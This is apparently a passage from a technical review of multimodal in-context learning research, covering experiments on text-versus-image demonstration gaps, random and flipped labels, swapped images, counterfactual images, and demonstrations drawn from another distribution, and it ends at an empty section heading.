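When a model fails on image demonstrations, it may have trouble with the images or with the problem itself. *TwinICL* separates these possibilities by presenting each problem in two versions, one that lists the names of the shapes in each row and one that shows the row as a picture. The shapes come from a vocabulary of 12. Both versions have the same demonstrations in the same order and the same query, with answers given as text, and neither includes an instruction.

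The researchers tested six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), three from the Qwen3.5 family and three from the Gemma 4 family. With 16 demonstrations, accuracy was 12 to 29 percentage points lower on images than on text, and 20 points lower on average. Every model was also more accurate on text with 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations. The table shows the results with 16 demonstrations, averaged over the six models.

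| Family of rules | Example | Text | Images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection (7 rules) | Name the second of five shapes | 75.6% | 43.9% | 31.7 |
| Transformation (19) | Reverse the row | 36.8% | 12.1% | 24.7 |
| Aggregation (2) | Count the distinct shapes | 82.8% | 66.8% | 16.0 |
| Relation (10) | Answer "foo" if two shapes match, "bar" if not | 63.1% | 61.0% | 2.1 |

The family averages hide large differences between rules. When the rule was to name the second of five shapes, Gemma 4-31B was correct 99.6% of the time in text but only 23.4% in images, where picking one of the five at random would give 20%. When the rule was to name the first shape, it was correct 98.9% of the time in images.

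Failure to recognize the shapes cannot account for all of this. Qwen3.5-27B reversed rows of five and seven shapes correctly in 97.2% and 93.2% of image queries, which it could not have done without identifying nearly all the shapes and their order. When the rule was to rotate the row by two places, which requires the same shapes in a different order, its accuracy on images never exceeded 6.4%. In text, its accuracy on the rotation rules was between 30% and 65%, so the difficulty with images lies in inferring the rule from the pictures or in applying the rule to produce the answer.

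### When a small gap means nothing

The small gap between text and image scores on relation rules partly reflects failure in both formats. Six of the ten rules in this family depend on whether one particular pair of neighbours in a row of seven matches. On these, nearly every score is close to 50% in both text and images, which is what guessing would give. The small gap therefore doesn't show that models compare shapes about as well in pictures as in text.

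A row of seven has 21 possible pairs of positions. If half the demonstrations contain a match at the relevant pair, a wrong pair will agree with any one label about half the time, and with all sixteen about once in 65,000 cases. A learner that considered only pairs would therefore nearly always find the right one, so the demonstrations do not explain this failure.

Scores are much higher on three other rules, which compare the first and last shapes. They are mostly between 75% and 100%, but a constant answer could explain some of them. Three of the six models have identical image scores, 88.7% for rows of five and 88.0% for rows of seven, and one of them has the same scores in text. The simplest explanation is that they answered "bar" every time. If the program draws two shapes at random from 12, they will differ in 11 cases out of 12, so always answering "bar" would score very well. If shapes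 are drawn this way, always giving the more common label would average about 62% over the whole family, and the models' averages range from 58.7% to 65.0%. An evaluator therefore needs to compare each score with the best constant answer as well as with a coin toss.

These figures are also provisional. The plan calls for 912 runs per model at 16 shots, covering four text styles, four colour schemes and three random seeds, but the reported results use only 606. Twenty-one rules have complete coverage, while the other seventeen (the six neighbour comparisons and eleven rules that swap or reverse part of a row) were tested in only one text style and one colour scheme. All 38 rules count equally in the averages despite this. The missing runs could change some scores, especially for text, where scores vary widely among the swapping rules. Three models have even fewer runs at lower shot counts.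 The consistent advantage for text across all models and shot counts is more secure than the size of any one gap.

Three seeds also give limited information about how results depend on the choice of demonstrations. On other benchmarks, *ActICL* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) raised GPT-5.6-Sol's average score by 3.5 points over standard retrieval just by using a trained agent to choose its four demonstrations.

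### Inferring a rule and executing it

A model can fail a hidden-rule test because it doesn't infer the rule, or because it infers the rule but misapplies it. To separate these failures, *TwinICL* repeats five of the tasks with the rule stated in the prompt. It tests GPT-5.4, a closed OpenAI model, and the open Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with 100 queries per task and no step-by-step reasoning. The table gives average accuracy.

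| Contents of the prompt | GPT-5.4, text | GPT-5.4, images | Qwen, text | Qwen, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and query | 100.0% | 81.0% | 97.6% | 45.4% |
| Rule, 16 inputs without answers, query | 100.0% | 65.8% | 97.0% | 54.6% |
| Rule, 16 demonstrations, query | 100.0% | 93.2% | 97.8% | 70.4% |
| 16 demonstrations and query | 67.8% | 59.4% | 64.8% | 38.2% |

The first row shows that images cause difficulty even when the model doesn't have to infer the rule. It still has to identify the shapes, apply the rule and write the answer correctly. Adding sixteen pictures without answers made GPT-5.4 worse and Qwen somewhat better. Adding the answers to those pictures then helped both models, even though the prompt already stated the rule.

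The last two rows differ only in whether the prompt states the rule, so they give a rough division of the errors:

- execution loss = 100 − accuracy with the rule and demonstrations
- inference loss = accuracy with the rule and demonstrations − accuracy with demonstrations alone

For GPT-5.4, the execution loss is 0 points in text and 6.8 in images, while the inference loss is 32.2 in text and 33.8 in images. For Qwen, the execution loss is 2.2 in text and 29.6 in images, while the inference loss is 33.0 in text and 32.2 in images. Withholding the rule lowers each model's score by about as much in text as in images. On these five tasks, nearly all of the average gap between text and images comes from execution.

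However, the averages combine very different tasks. When GPT-5.4 was given both the demonstrations and the instruction to name the second of five shapes, it was right every time in text and images. With the demonstrations alone, it scored 27% in text and 20% in images, so it could apply the rule perfectly but rarely inferred it. When reversing a row of seven in images, it scored higher without the stated rule (96%) than with it (88%). The inference loss is then negative, so it can't be read literally as the accuracy lost by having to infer the rule. It is best treated as a diagnostic and calculated separately for each task.

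How many points a model loses when researchers withhold the rule also depends on whether it reasons before answering. In thinking mode, where it writes out intermediate steps, Qwen lost only 5.6 points in text but 55.4 in images.

In a second experiment on the same five tasks, the researchers kept the rule hidden but gave the models more help. They first added an instruction to learn the task from the demonstrations, then turned on thinking, and finally attached a correct caption listing the shapes in each picture.

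| Help so far | GPT-5.4, text | GPT-5.4, images | Qwen, text | Qwen, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 59.4% | 64.8% | 38.2% |
| Instruction | 84.2% | 73.6% | 65.8% | 34.2% |
| Instruction and thinking | 100.0% | 99.0% | 94.6% | 61.8% |
| Instruction, thinking and captions | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.6% | 97.0% |

GPT-5.4 could therefore infer all five rules from pictures, given the right conditions. Its low score without help reflects how it responds to a bare list of examples, not a fixed limit on what it can infer. Qwen also needed the captions, which suggests it had more trouble getting information from the pictures.

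The effects of these aids are not additive. Thinking without the instruction lowered Qwen's image score from 38.2% to 26.6%. It raised GPT-5.4's image score to 98.6% but lowered its score on one text task, merging adjacent duplicates, from 99% to 52%. Adding the instruction raised that score to 100%. Some of this recovery may be due to formatting, because the instruction also told the model to give only the answer, and the scoring counted any extra words as an error. An audit of a deployed system should use that system's instructions and reasoning settings, since results from other settings may be wrong by tens of percentage points in either direction.

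### Questions that give part of the rule away

*True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TrueMICL, a dataset of seven tasks designed to be unsolvable without the pictures in the demonstrations. The tasks combine simple pictures with unfamiliar relations between picture and answer. In the clock task, for example, the answer in each demonstration is the product of the two numbers the clock's hands point to. In another, the model must learn names for unfamiliar characters.

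The experiment tested three open models under three conditions: no demonstrations, the text of four demonstrations without their pictures, and four complete demonstrations. Qwen2-VL averaged 36.4%, 41.0% and 77.7% in these conditions, so most of its improvement required the pictures. The other two models gained less, reaching 42.0% and 44.6%. On the ordinary questions of VQAv2, Qwen2-VL scored 78.6%, 78.7% and 79.1% in the same three conditions.

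One TrueMICL task, Sudoku, does not meet Chen and colleagues' requirement that solving it depend on the demonstrations. Qwen2-VL solved 88% of the Sudoku problems without any, evidently because it recognised the puzzle. When Sudoku is excluded, the model's average rises from 27.8% without demonstrations to 75.1% with four. In a check with human participants, 20 people generally failed without demonstrations and improved once they saw some.

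Less obviously, the wording of a question can reveal part of the rule. One TrueMICL prompt asks for "the mathematical result of the blue number and the red number". From this, a model can infer that the task is arithmetic and which numbers to use, but not which operation to apply. In the Bayesian terms of the previous section, the question removes most candidate rules before the first demonstration.

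In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured how much task-specific questions help by replacing them with a general instruction to look at the demonstrations and answer the final query. On the clock task, Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 70.4% to 12.8%, averaged over prompts with one, two and four demonstrations. On an operator task like the one with the question mark, its score fell only from 86.1% to 76.7%, perhaps because an arithmetic expression is easy to recognize as arithmetic. The same model scored 99.8% on the two tasks when the examples were in text, and also when it first wrote down what the pictures showed. It could read the pictures and infer the rules, but it often failed to do both in a single step.

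### Training on rules that the prompt never states

Shabtay and colleagues suspected that vision-language models had too little training in inferring rules from demonstrations. They built MIME, a training set of 23,578 prompts with one to five demonstrations each. The rules concern polygon sides, shape concepts, changes to coloured grids, numbers on triangles, and counting or arithmetic with objects. All the prompts share one general instruction that doesn't state the rule.

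Fine-tuning on MIME raised three models' average accuracy on 11 other tasks by 8.1 to 18.0 points. Qwen3-VL-8B's average, for example, rose from 62.3% to 77.4%, and its scores on ordinary single-image tests did not fall.

Shabtay and colleagues then trained the same model on the same examples, but with the rule written in each prompt. On five TrueMICL tasks with four demonstrations, accuracy was 66.6% before training, 78.9% after training with stated rules, and 88.6% after training with hidden rules. Some of the gain therefore comes from practice with similar pictures and demonstrations, and having to infer the rule adds to it.

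They also tried withholding labels during training. The program hid each demonstration's answer with a probability of one half but kept its picture, so that a demonstration without an answer could help only through what it showed. Average accuracy stayed within about a point of ordinary MIME training. The resulting model did cope better with changes to the prompt. When the researchers removed the general instruction, its TrueMICL average fell by 0.5 points, compared with 6.8 for the model with ordinary MIME training. (They also found changes in attention to the demonstration images, which belong with the evidence from inside models.)

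The comparison with much larger models needs care. The table gives the clock score, the average score on the other four TrueMICL tasks, and the average on all five, for prompts containing the general instruction and one, two or four demonstrations.

| Model | Clock | Other four tasks | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.3% | 76.4% | 69.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.1% | 86.1% | 76.1% |
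| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 31.0% | 86.8% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.8% | 70.5% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with MIME | 62.8% | 79.6% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with MIME and withheld labels | 70.1% | 80.1% | 78.1% |

The small trained model matches or beats Claude Opus 5 overall only because of the clock task. On the other four tasks together, it is about six points behind. The averages also include prompts with a single demonstration, which may not be enough to determine the rule. A clock with its hands at 2 and 6 and the label 12 fits "multiply the numbers", but it also fits "always answer 12". Some of the larger models' errors may be reasonable answers under a different rule.

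The MIME models may also have learned something narrower than a general ability to infer rules. Shabtay and colleagues dropped tests whose images looked too much like the training images, but two tasks can share a kind of rule even when their pictures look nothing alike. For example, arithmetic on triangles resembles arithmetic on clocks. When the researchers left the triangle problems out of ordinary MIME training, the TrueMICL average fell by 10.2 points, while leaving out any other source changed it by at most 2.6. The small regression models had the same difficulty, since nobody could measure the distance between two natural tasks.

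### What a hidden-rule score can support

A high score on a well-controlled test of this kind is strong evidence that the model can infer rules like the tested ones from correct demonstrations and apply them, under the tested instructions and settings. A low score is harder to interpret without two other versions of the test, one that states the rule and one that describes the pictures in words.

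The tests cover only some of what demonstrations do. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniICL*, sort tasks into six levels by what the demonstrations contribute:

- perception, where they direct attention to the relevant part of a picture
- imitation, where they supply a style or structure to reproduce
- conception, where they attach new names to new concepts
- deduction, where they show the steps of a process
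- analogy, where they share an unstated rule that the model must transfer
- discernment, where they convey standards of judgement, such as what makes a picture beautiful or a forgery

TwinICL's rules belong to the analogy level, and the tasks with invented names belong to the conception level. The other levels are harder to test with a generated rule and an exact answer. For example, no formula determines whether a photograph is beautiful. For such tasks, Xu and colleagues put explicit criteria and short reasons into the demonstrations.

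Clean rows of shapes also avoid the conflicts with training that make natural tasks difficult. A model has no habitual answer for a row with a heart, a square and a circle, but it has a very strong one for how many legs a bird has. With 16 demonstrations, five of the six open models counted the shapes in a picture correctly at least 92.9% of the time. This gives no reason to expect them to count the legs of a three-legged peacock correctly, because the right count in the shapes task never conflicted with what they had learned in training.

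A high score on these tests does not imply that a model resists attack, because every demonstration is correct and follows the same rule as the query. Getting better at inferring rules may make a model easier to mislead. When Shabtay and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B four demonstrations that followed a different rule from the query, its accuracy fell from 66.6% to 16.4%. The same change lowered the accuracy of the MIME-trained model from 88.6% to 10.0%.

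## Experiments that change one part of the demonstrations

A hidden-rule test can show that a model used its demonstrations, but not which part. Researchers test this by running the same queries twice and changing one part of the demonstrations between runs: the answers, the images, their order or their similarity to the query. A drop in accuracy means the model was relying on that part. If accuracy stays the same, the model may have ignored that part or found the same information elsewhere in the prompt.

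The effect also depends on how the demonstrations are changed. Suppose they are a photograph of a dog labelled 4 and a photograph of a parrot labelled 2. Deleting the photographs removes information, whereas swapping them adds false information, because the dog is now labelled 2. A model that learns from the pairing of photographs and labels should do worse after the swap than after the deletion.

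### Random labels and flipped labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave language models 16 demonstrations and replaced each correct label with one drawn at random from the task's possible labels. They tested six models, the largest being GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

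Other changes usually lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences reduced scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the input in the usual way. Demonstrations that did not pair inputs with labels helped little or did harm. Min and colleagues concluded that the models mainly learned what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and how to format an answer. Some results differed from the averages, though. On a dataset of financial phrases, random labels lowered the score of one model, GPT-J, by nearly 14 points.

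A year later, in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei, Wei and colleagues flipped the labels instead, so that every positive review in the prompt was labeled "negative" and vice versa. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would get 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing.

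The two results are compatible, partly because the studies changed the labels in different ways. In a task with two labels, random labelling leaves about half the labels correct. In Bayesian terms, such demonstrations favour neither "label as usual" nor "label in reverse", so the model's prior from training determines which rule it follows. Flipped labels all favour the reversed rule. The studies also tested different sets of models. GPT-3, the largest model in the earlier study, did not follow flipped labels in the later one.

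Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning. Large models lost little accuracy, and small models lost much more. Training on instructions improved Google's 8-billion-weight PaLM model by 9.6 points with these labels, but it made the PaLM models less likely to follow flipped labels. Scored against the unflipped labels, the instruction-trained models never fell clearly below guessing, while the original versions fell as low as 31%. A test with invented labels therefore cannot replace a test with flipped labels.

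A model can follow flipped labels some of the time without learning the reversed task well. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found that LLaMa and Falcon models usually performed significantly worse with flipped labels than with the original ones. The results are averages over 100 sets of demonstrations, using the longest prompts tested for each task.

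Recent work does not support a clear size threshold for learning flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, including two with about 1.3 billion weights, could learn flipped labels on tasks that require understanding a passage. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot, based on tests of sentiment and of whether one sentence implies another. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested whether models could swap "Yes" and "No" answers. They did very badly when prompted with demonstrations alone and much better when fine-tuned on the examples.

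The clearest recent comparison by model size comes from vision-language models. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL models 32 demonstrations with shuffled labels, on drawings of simple shapes. The largest version, with 235 billion weights, scored 57.5% with these demonstrations and 81.1% with none. The version with 2 billion weights scored 63.4% with them and 63.7% without. In Min and colleagues' study, demonstrations with random labels were better than none. For the large Qwen model they were much worse, so it is unsafe to assume that the earlier finding that labels hardly matter applies to it. The small model's steady score is not evidence that it can tell wrong labels from correct ones, since it may barely respond to correct labels too.

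### Removing and swapping images

Baldassini and colleagues made the corresponding changes to images. They mainly used IDEFICS, an open model with 9 billion weights and the same design as Flamingo. The table gives its scores with 16 randomly chosen demonstrations on naming objects (CIFAR-100), writing captions (MS-COCO) and answering questions about photographs (VQAv2). The caption score measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100.

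| Change to the demonstrations | Objects | Captions | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 103.7 | 55.4 |
| No images | 39.2 | 78.0 | 53.2 |
| Images swapped for random ones | 6.7 | 28.4 | 52.9 |
| Questions swapped for random ones | – | – | 38.5 |

For objects and captions, swapping the demonstration images hurt performance far more than removing them, so IDEFICS was using the pairing of image and text. With swapped images, its captions drifted towards the most common phrases in the dataset. When the prompt also contained questions, performance depended heavily on the questions and hardly at all on the demonstration images. The experiment left the query's own image unchanged, so these results do not show that the model ignored it.

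OpenFlamingo, a second implementation of the same design, behaved differently on captions. With 16 demonstrations, random images lowered its score only from 96.5 to 90.6. Baldassini and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the training data, since IDEFICS learned from longer and cleaner web pages. A result about how one model uses images may therefore not hold for another model, even one with the same architecture.

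### Similar demonstrations and their order

Choosing demonstrations that resemble the query often raises accuracy considerably. IDEFICS's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 49.7% to 75.7% when 16 retrieved demonstrations replaced random ones. But similar pictures tend to have the same label, so retrieval also puts the right answer into the prompt more often. Baldassini and colleagues found that a vote among the retrieved demonstrations' labels, weighted by similarity to the query, reached 81.2% without using the language model.

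Changing one part of the retrieved demonstrations at a time supports the same conclusion. IDEFICS still scored 72.1% on CIFAR-100 when the retrieved labels were paired with random images, but it scored 2.1% when the retrieved images were paired with random labels. Most of the gain from retrieval on this task therefore came from the retrieved labels.

Balancing the labels is another way to test this. For two yes-or-no tasks, detecting hateful memes and judging the sentiment of sentences shown as pictures, Baldassini and colleagues retrieved equal numbers of demonstrations from each class, so the model could no longer get the answer by counting labels. They report that the average gain from retrieval fell from 18.9 to 8.4 points, though the scores in their table average to a smaller drop, from 16.9 to 10.0. On the sentiment task with 32 demonstrations, balancing did not lower the score, so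 similarity must sometimes help in other ways. Position may be one of them, because the most similar demonstration still came last and would often have the query's label.

Order made a large difference on the same sentiment task. With 16 demonstrations, putting the most similar one first instead of last lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 67.7%. On the other eleven datasets, the same reversal changed the score by less than five points, so an auditor who tests order on only one task could easily misjudge how much it matters on others.

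Anyone who reports a gain from retrieved demonstrations should also compare the model with a vote among the labels of those demonstrations. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) includes this comparison in an audit of text labelling. It also changes the demonstrations' labels so that they contradict the written definitions in the prompt.

### Pictures that contradict the usual answer

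Wang and colleagues at Princeton University designed their study to rule out several of these shortcuts. It has five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another. Each task uses ordinary images, where the usual answer is right, and edited images, where it is wrong. An edited image might show a pink raven or a diamond-shaped stop sign.

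The image generator Gemini produced both kinds of image, so picture style should not reveal the answer. Two annotators answered the question for each image without knowing the intended label. The researchers kept an image only if both annotators gave that label and found the picture clear. Of 936 edited candidates, 510 passed, and leg counting had the lowest pass rate, at 36.4%. The main test set has those 510 images and 650 ordinary ones.

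The prompts contained 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations. With N demonstrations and L possible labels, the sampling procedure took N/L demonstrations, rounded down, from each label and chose the rest at random. For example, with 16 demonstrations and five possible leg counts, each count appeared three times and the remaining demonstration was chosen at random. Copying the most common label would therefore help a model very little. The prompts also mixed ordinary and edited images as evenly as possible.

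Accuracy varied widely across the ten context draws in each condition. On leg counting with 16 demonstrations, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model averaged 53.7%, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points across draws. Some of this variation comes from randomness in how the model samples answers, but a result of 40% or 68% would not have been unusual in an audit that used a single draw.

The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, between 0 and 16 demonstrations.

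| Task | 32B, edited | 32B, ordinary | 235B, edited | 235B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg counting | +32.6 | −7.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Animal colour | +15.3 | −3.8 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Sign shape | +12.3 | 0.0 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | +21.0 | −0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Spatial relation | +5.2 | −0.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |
| All tasks | +15.1 | −1.6 | +27.2 | +2.9 |

On every task, both models gained more on edited images than on ordinary ones. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were more even across the two kinds of image, though the 8-billion version's score fell by 11.5 points on edited images in the direction task. Models with about 30 billion parameters from four other families also improved on the full test set, by 11.5 to 30.3 points.

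These results conflict with Vo and colleagues' finding that demonstrations barely help with such images. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier result to too few demonstrations with too little variety in their labels.

A switch from recalling to counting could explain the fall in accuracy on ordinary animals. Recalling that dogs have four legs gives the right answer for nearly every ordinary dog, while counting sometimes goes wrong. A model that counts therefore misses some easy answers but has a better chance on the edited pictures.

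However, some of the published figures are inconsistent. Weighting the five tasks by the stated numbers of edited images gives the 235B model a gain of 22.6 points, not 27.2. For leg counting, the study lists 90 ordinary and 110 edited images. With those counts, the 32B model's changes on the two sets should average 14.8 points, but the reported overall gain is 20.7. The overall gain would match the two separate changes if about 30% of the images were ordinary. If instead the listed counts, the overall gain and the change on edited images are correct, accuracy on ordinary animals rose by about 6 points.

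The fall is still the more likely interpretation. Without demonstrations, seven of the ten models in the comparison across families scored exactly 30.0% on leg counting. A model that always gave the usual number would get this score if 30% of the images were ordinary. Performance on edited images clearly improved, but the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

### Is it only the format?

Ordinary and edited images come with the same question, possible answers and required format. If demonstrations taught only the format, they should correct formatting errors on both kinds of image and raise accuracy on both by similar amounts. The gain is concentrated on edited images, which is evidence that something else changed.

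A possible objection is that ordinary images had no room to improve. This is a fair point about colour and shape, where most of the larger models already scored over 95% on ordinary images. But the 32B model's accuracy on all ordinary images was 86.9% without demonstrations, and it used none of the 13 points that remained. One can also measure the share of errors that demonstrations remove:

(accuracy with 16 − accuracy with 0) / (1 − accuracy with 0)

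For the 32B model on animal colour, accuracy on edited images rose from 70.0% to 96.7%, removing 89% of the errors. (The 26.7-point gain also does not match the 15.3 in the breakdown by task.) Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.7% to 87.9%, increasing the errors by 46%.

The argument applies better to the larger Qwen3-VL models than to some others. Qwen3.5-27B's score on the direction of simple drawn objects rose from 15.0% without demonstrations to 99.9% with 16. Those drawings have no usual answer to overcome, so the model's large gains on direction may well come from learning what the question or the answer format requires.

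Another possibility is that the demonstrations merely make unusual answers seem more likely. A prompt with equal numbers of one-, two-, three-, four- and five-legged animals suggests that 3 is a perfectly normal answer. This would help on edited images and hurt on ordinary ones, which is the pattern in the leg-counting results. It cannot be sufficient, though, because the model still has to pick the right unusual answer. When Wang and colleagues kept the 16 demonstrations but made their pictures blank, the 32B model's leg-counting accuracy was 28.4%, lower than the 32.1% it got with no demonstrations and far below the 54.4% it got with the full ones. (These and the following scores come from runs in which the model always gave its most probable answer.)

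Changing the task in the demonstrations helps show where the gain comes from. Demonstrations of counting simple shapes produced about half the full gain, raising accuracy on animal legs to 43.5%, although they included no animals with unusual numbers of legs. Naming the colours of animals raised accuracy only to 34.6%, and naming the shapes of traffic signs lowered it to 25.2%, so longer prompts and a general reminder to look at pictures don't explain the gain. Practice at counting explains part of it, and seeing animals with unusual numbers of legs may explain the rest.

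These controls do not show what causes the gain on the direction task. All the task's ordinary images show objects facing front, back, left or right, and all its edited images show them facing up or down. With 16 demonstrations, every prompt contained at least two examples each of "up" and "down". The model could have improved because it relied less on how particular objects usually stand, or simply because it became more likely to give two rare answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary and edited images have different labels, and treat the task as a test of rare orientations.

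The demonstrations also helped when the prompt stated the usual answer. Without demonstrations, adding the sentence "Dogs typically have 4 legs", or its equivalent for another animal, before the query lowered the 32B model's leg-counting accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%. With this reminder still in the prompt, 16 demonstrations raised accuracy to 51.0%, a gain about as large as without the reminder.

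### Hiding parts of the picture from the model

Wang and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors inside the models. Qwen3-VL converts each image into 256 visual tokens, each covering a small square of the picture. The researchers used LatentLens to find the words closest in meaning to each token's internal representation. In the picture of the three-legged peacock, some tokens correspond to "peacock" and support the usual answer, while others correspond to "legs" and support the correct one.

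They first measured attention, which is how strongly the model draws on each token as it writes its answer. If the 32B model spread its attention evenly over the image, each token would receive about 0.0039 of the total. With 16 demonstrations, the average identity token (such as "peacock") received 0.0029 less than before, and the average token for the relevant evidence (such as "legs") received 0.0012 more. Attention shifted the same way in Gemma-4 models. More attention to a token doesn't prove that the token determined the answer, so they also intervened.

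They gave the model no demonstrations and blocked it from attending to the identity tokens while it wrote its answer. As a control, they blocked the same number of randomly chosen tokens from parts of the picture that supported neither answer. The table gives accuracy on ordinary and edited images together.

| Condition | Qwen3-VL 32B, legs | Qwen3-VL 32B, colour | Gemma-4 31B, legs | Gemma-4 31B, colour |
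|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 32.1% | 80.3% | 40.9% | 82.5% |
| Random tokens blocked | 28.2% | 83.8% | 36.5% | 82.5% |
| Identity tokens blocked | 46.3% | 95.3% | 58.8% | 91.7% |
| 16 demonstrations, nothing blocked | 54.4% | 92.2% | 73.9% | 92.8% |

Hiding the animal's identity helped both models much more than hiding random tokens, so some of the errors must come from recognising the animal. The picture still contained enough evidence for a better answer. In the reverse test, the researchers gave the 32B model 16 demonstrations and blocked the tokens for the legs in the query. Its accuracy fell from 54.4% to 24.3%, so the demonstrations did not help when the model could not use the relevant part of the picture.

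These tests show that identity tokens cause errors and that demonstrations reduce attention to them, but not that reduced attention is the main way demonstrations work. On legs, demonstrations helped much more than blocking did, so they probably do something else too. The evidence is less direct for direction and spatial relation, which have no single usual answer and where the researchers blocked the tokens for the named object. For Gemma-4 on spatial relation, blocking raised accuracy by only 1.7 points and demonstrations by 0.9.

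### Abilities that the model lacks

If demonstrations only help a model avoid giving its usual answer, they should help little when the model cannot do the task. Consistent with this, demonstrations improved leg counting less for edited animals with four or five legs, whose legs are harder to count, than for those with fewer.

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly with 450 drawings of 8 to 16 simple shapes, which have no usual count to interfere with the answer. Demonstrations improved accuracy for some totals but not others, and for 10 and 15 shapes accuracy was lower with demonstrations than without. The researchers conclude that a few demonstrations can bring out a reliable ability but don't dependably strengthen a weak one.

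Improvement is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure is. If accuracy on edited images rises with demonstrations and the controls rule out shortcuts, the model almost certainly had the ability already. If accuracy does not rise, the model may lack the ability, or it may have trouble with a long prompt full of pictures. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 counted simple circles correctly 95.0% of the time without demonstrations but only 23.3% of the time with 16, so the demonstrations hid an ability the model had.

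## Experiments with demonstrations from another distribution

Correct demonstrations can still come from a different hospital, camera or set of questions than the query. To measure how much this mismatch hurts performance, researchers test a model on the same queries with matching demonstrations, with mismatched ones and with none.

### Swapping two sets of questions

Huang and colleagues tested OpenFlamingo on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, and TextVQA, whose questions are about text in pictures. Adding demonstrations from the same dataset as the query steadily raised accuracy, but adding demonstrations from the other dataset raised it little or not at all. For OK-VQA queries, retrieving the most similar demonstrations worked better than choosing them at random when the pool was OK-VQA, but worse when the pool was TextVQA.

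Two other models gave a less tidy picture. The table shows their accuracy, in per cent, with 16 demonstrations.

| Model and queries | No demonstrations | Matching, random | Matching, retrieved | Mismatched, random | Mismatched, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS2, OK-VQA | 56.5 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 56.5 | 56.2 |
| IDEFICS2, TextVQA | 64.6 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 68.6 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, OK-VQA | 54.1 | 54.9 | 58.8 | 53.3 | 48.5 |
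| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, TextVQA | 79.1 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 75.5 |

The results for OK-VQA queries fit the pattern. Retrieved demonstrations raised Qwen's accuracy by 4.7 points when they came from the same distribution as the queries and lowered it by 5.6 points when they did not. The pattern does not hold for TextVQA queries, where IDEFICS2 did better with demonstrations from OK-VQA than with those from TextVQA, and Qwen did best with no demonstrations.

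In these figures, the effect of retrieval depends more on which pool the demonstrations come from than on whether that pool matches the query. Retrieval from TextVQA did worse than random selection in all four comparisons (though by only 0.3 points in one), while retrieval from OK-VQA did better in three out of four. This may be because the answer to a TextVQA question is usually a word that appears in its picture, so a model that copies the answer to a similar question about another picture will usually be wrong.

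Huang and colleagues conclude that Qwen's performance does not differ significantly between matching and mismatched demonstrations. The difference is less than two points with 16 randomly chosen demonstrations, but more than ten points on OK-VQA queries with retrieved ones.

### Separating format from content

Huang and colleagues suspect that mismatched demonstrations hurt OpenFlamingo mainly by showing it the wrong answer format. An evaluator can check this by scoring every answer twice. Let e be the share of answers that exactly match a reference and m the share that a more lenient judge accepts as having the right meaning. The difference m − e is the share of correct answers lost to format, and the cost of the mismatch splits into two parts:

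e(match) − e(mismatch) = [m(match) − m(mismatch)] + [(m − e)(mismatch) − (m − e)(match)]

Suppose exact-match accuracy is 58% with matching demonstrations and 50% with mismatched ones, while the lenient judge gives 62% and 61%. Then one of the eight lost points comes from wrong content and seven from format.

Huang and colleagues did not score the swapped datasets both ways, so the split for OpenFlamingo is unknown. They rely on Zong and colleagues' earlier finding that most of the benefit of demonstrations disappears under a lenient judge. That finding is about the gain from matching demonstrations and may not hold for the loss from mismatched ones.

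Their own later results, all with matching demonstrations, are indirect evidence that demonstrations can help by teaching the answer format. On TextVQA and OK-VQA, where the scoring compares strings, the best result with one to eight demonstrations beat the result with none in 16 of 24 cases. On three other datasets, where a language model judged the answers, this happened in only 15 of 42 cases. Llama-3.2-11B went from 53.9% to 74.5% on TextVQA after a single demonstration, but it gained at most 1.3 points on any of the judged datasets. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the scoring method. But it seems much more likely that Llama gained 20 points from one demonstration by learning the answer format than by learning to read text in images.

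Huang and colleagues also tried mismatched demonstrations on two of the judged datasets, ScienceQA and A-OKVQA. Mismatched demonstrations sometimes worked better than matching ones, and did so consistently for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on A-OKVQA.

### Adding written reasoning

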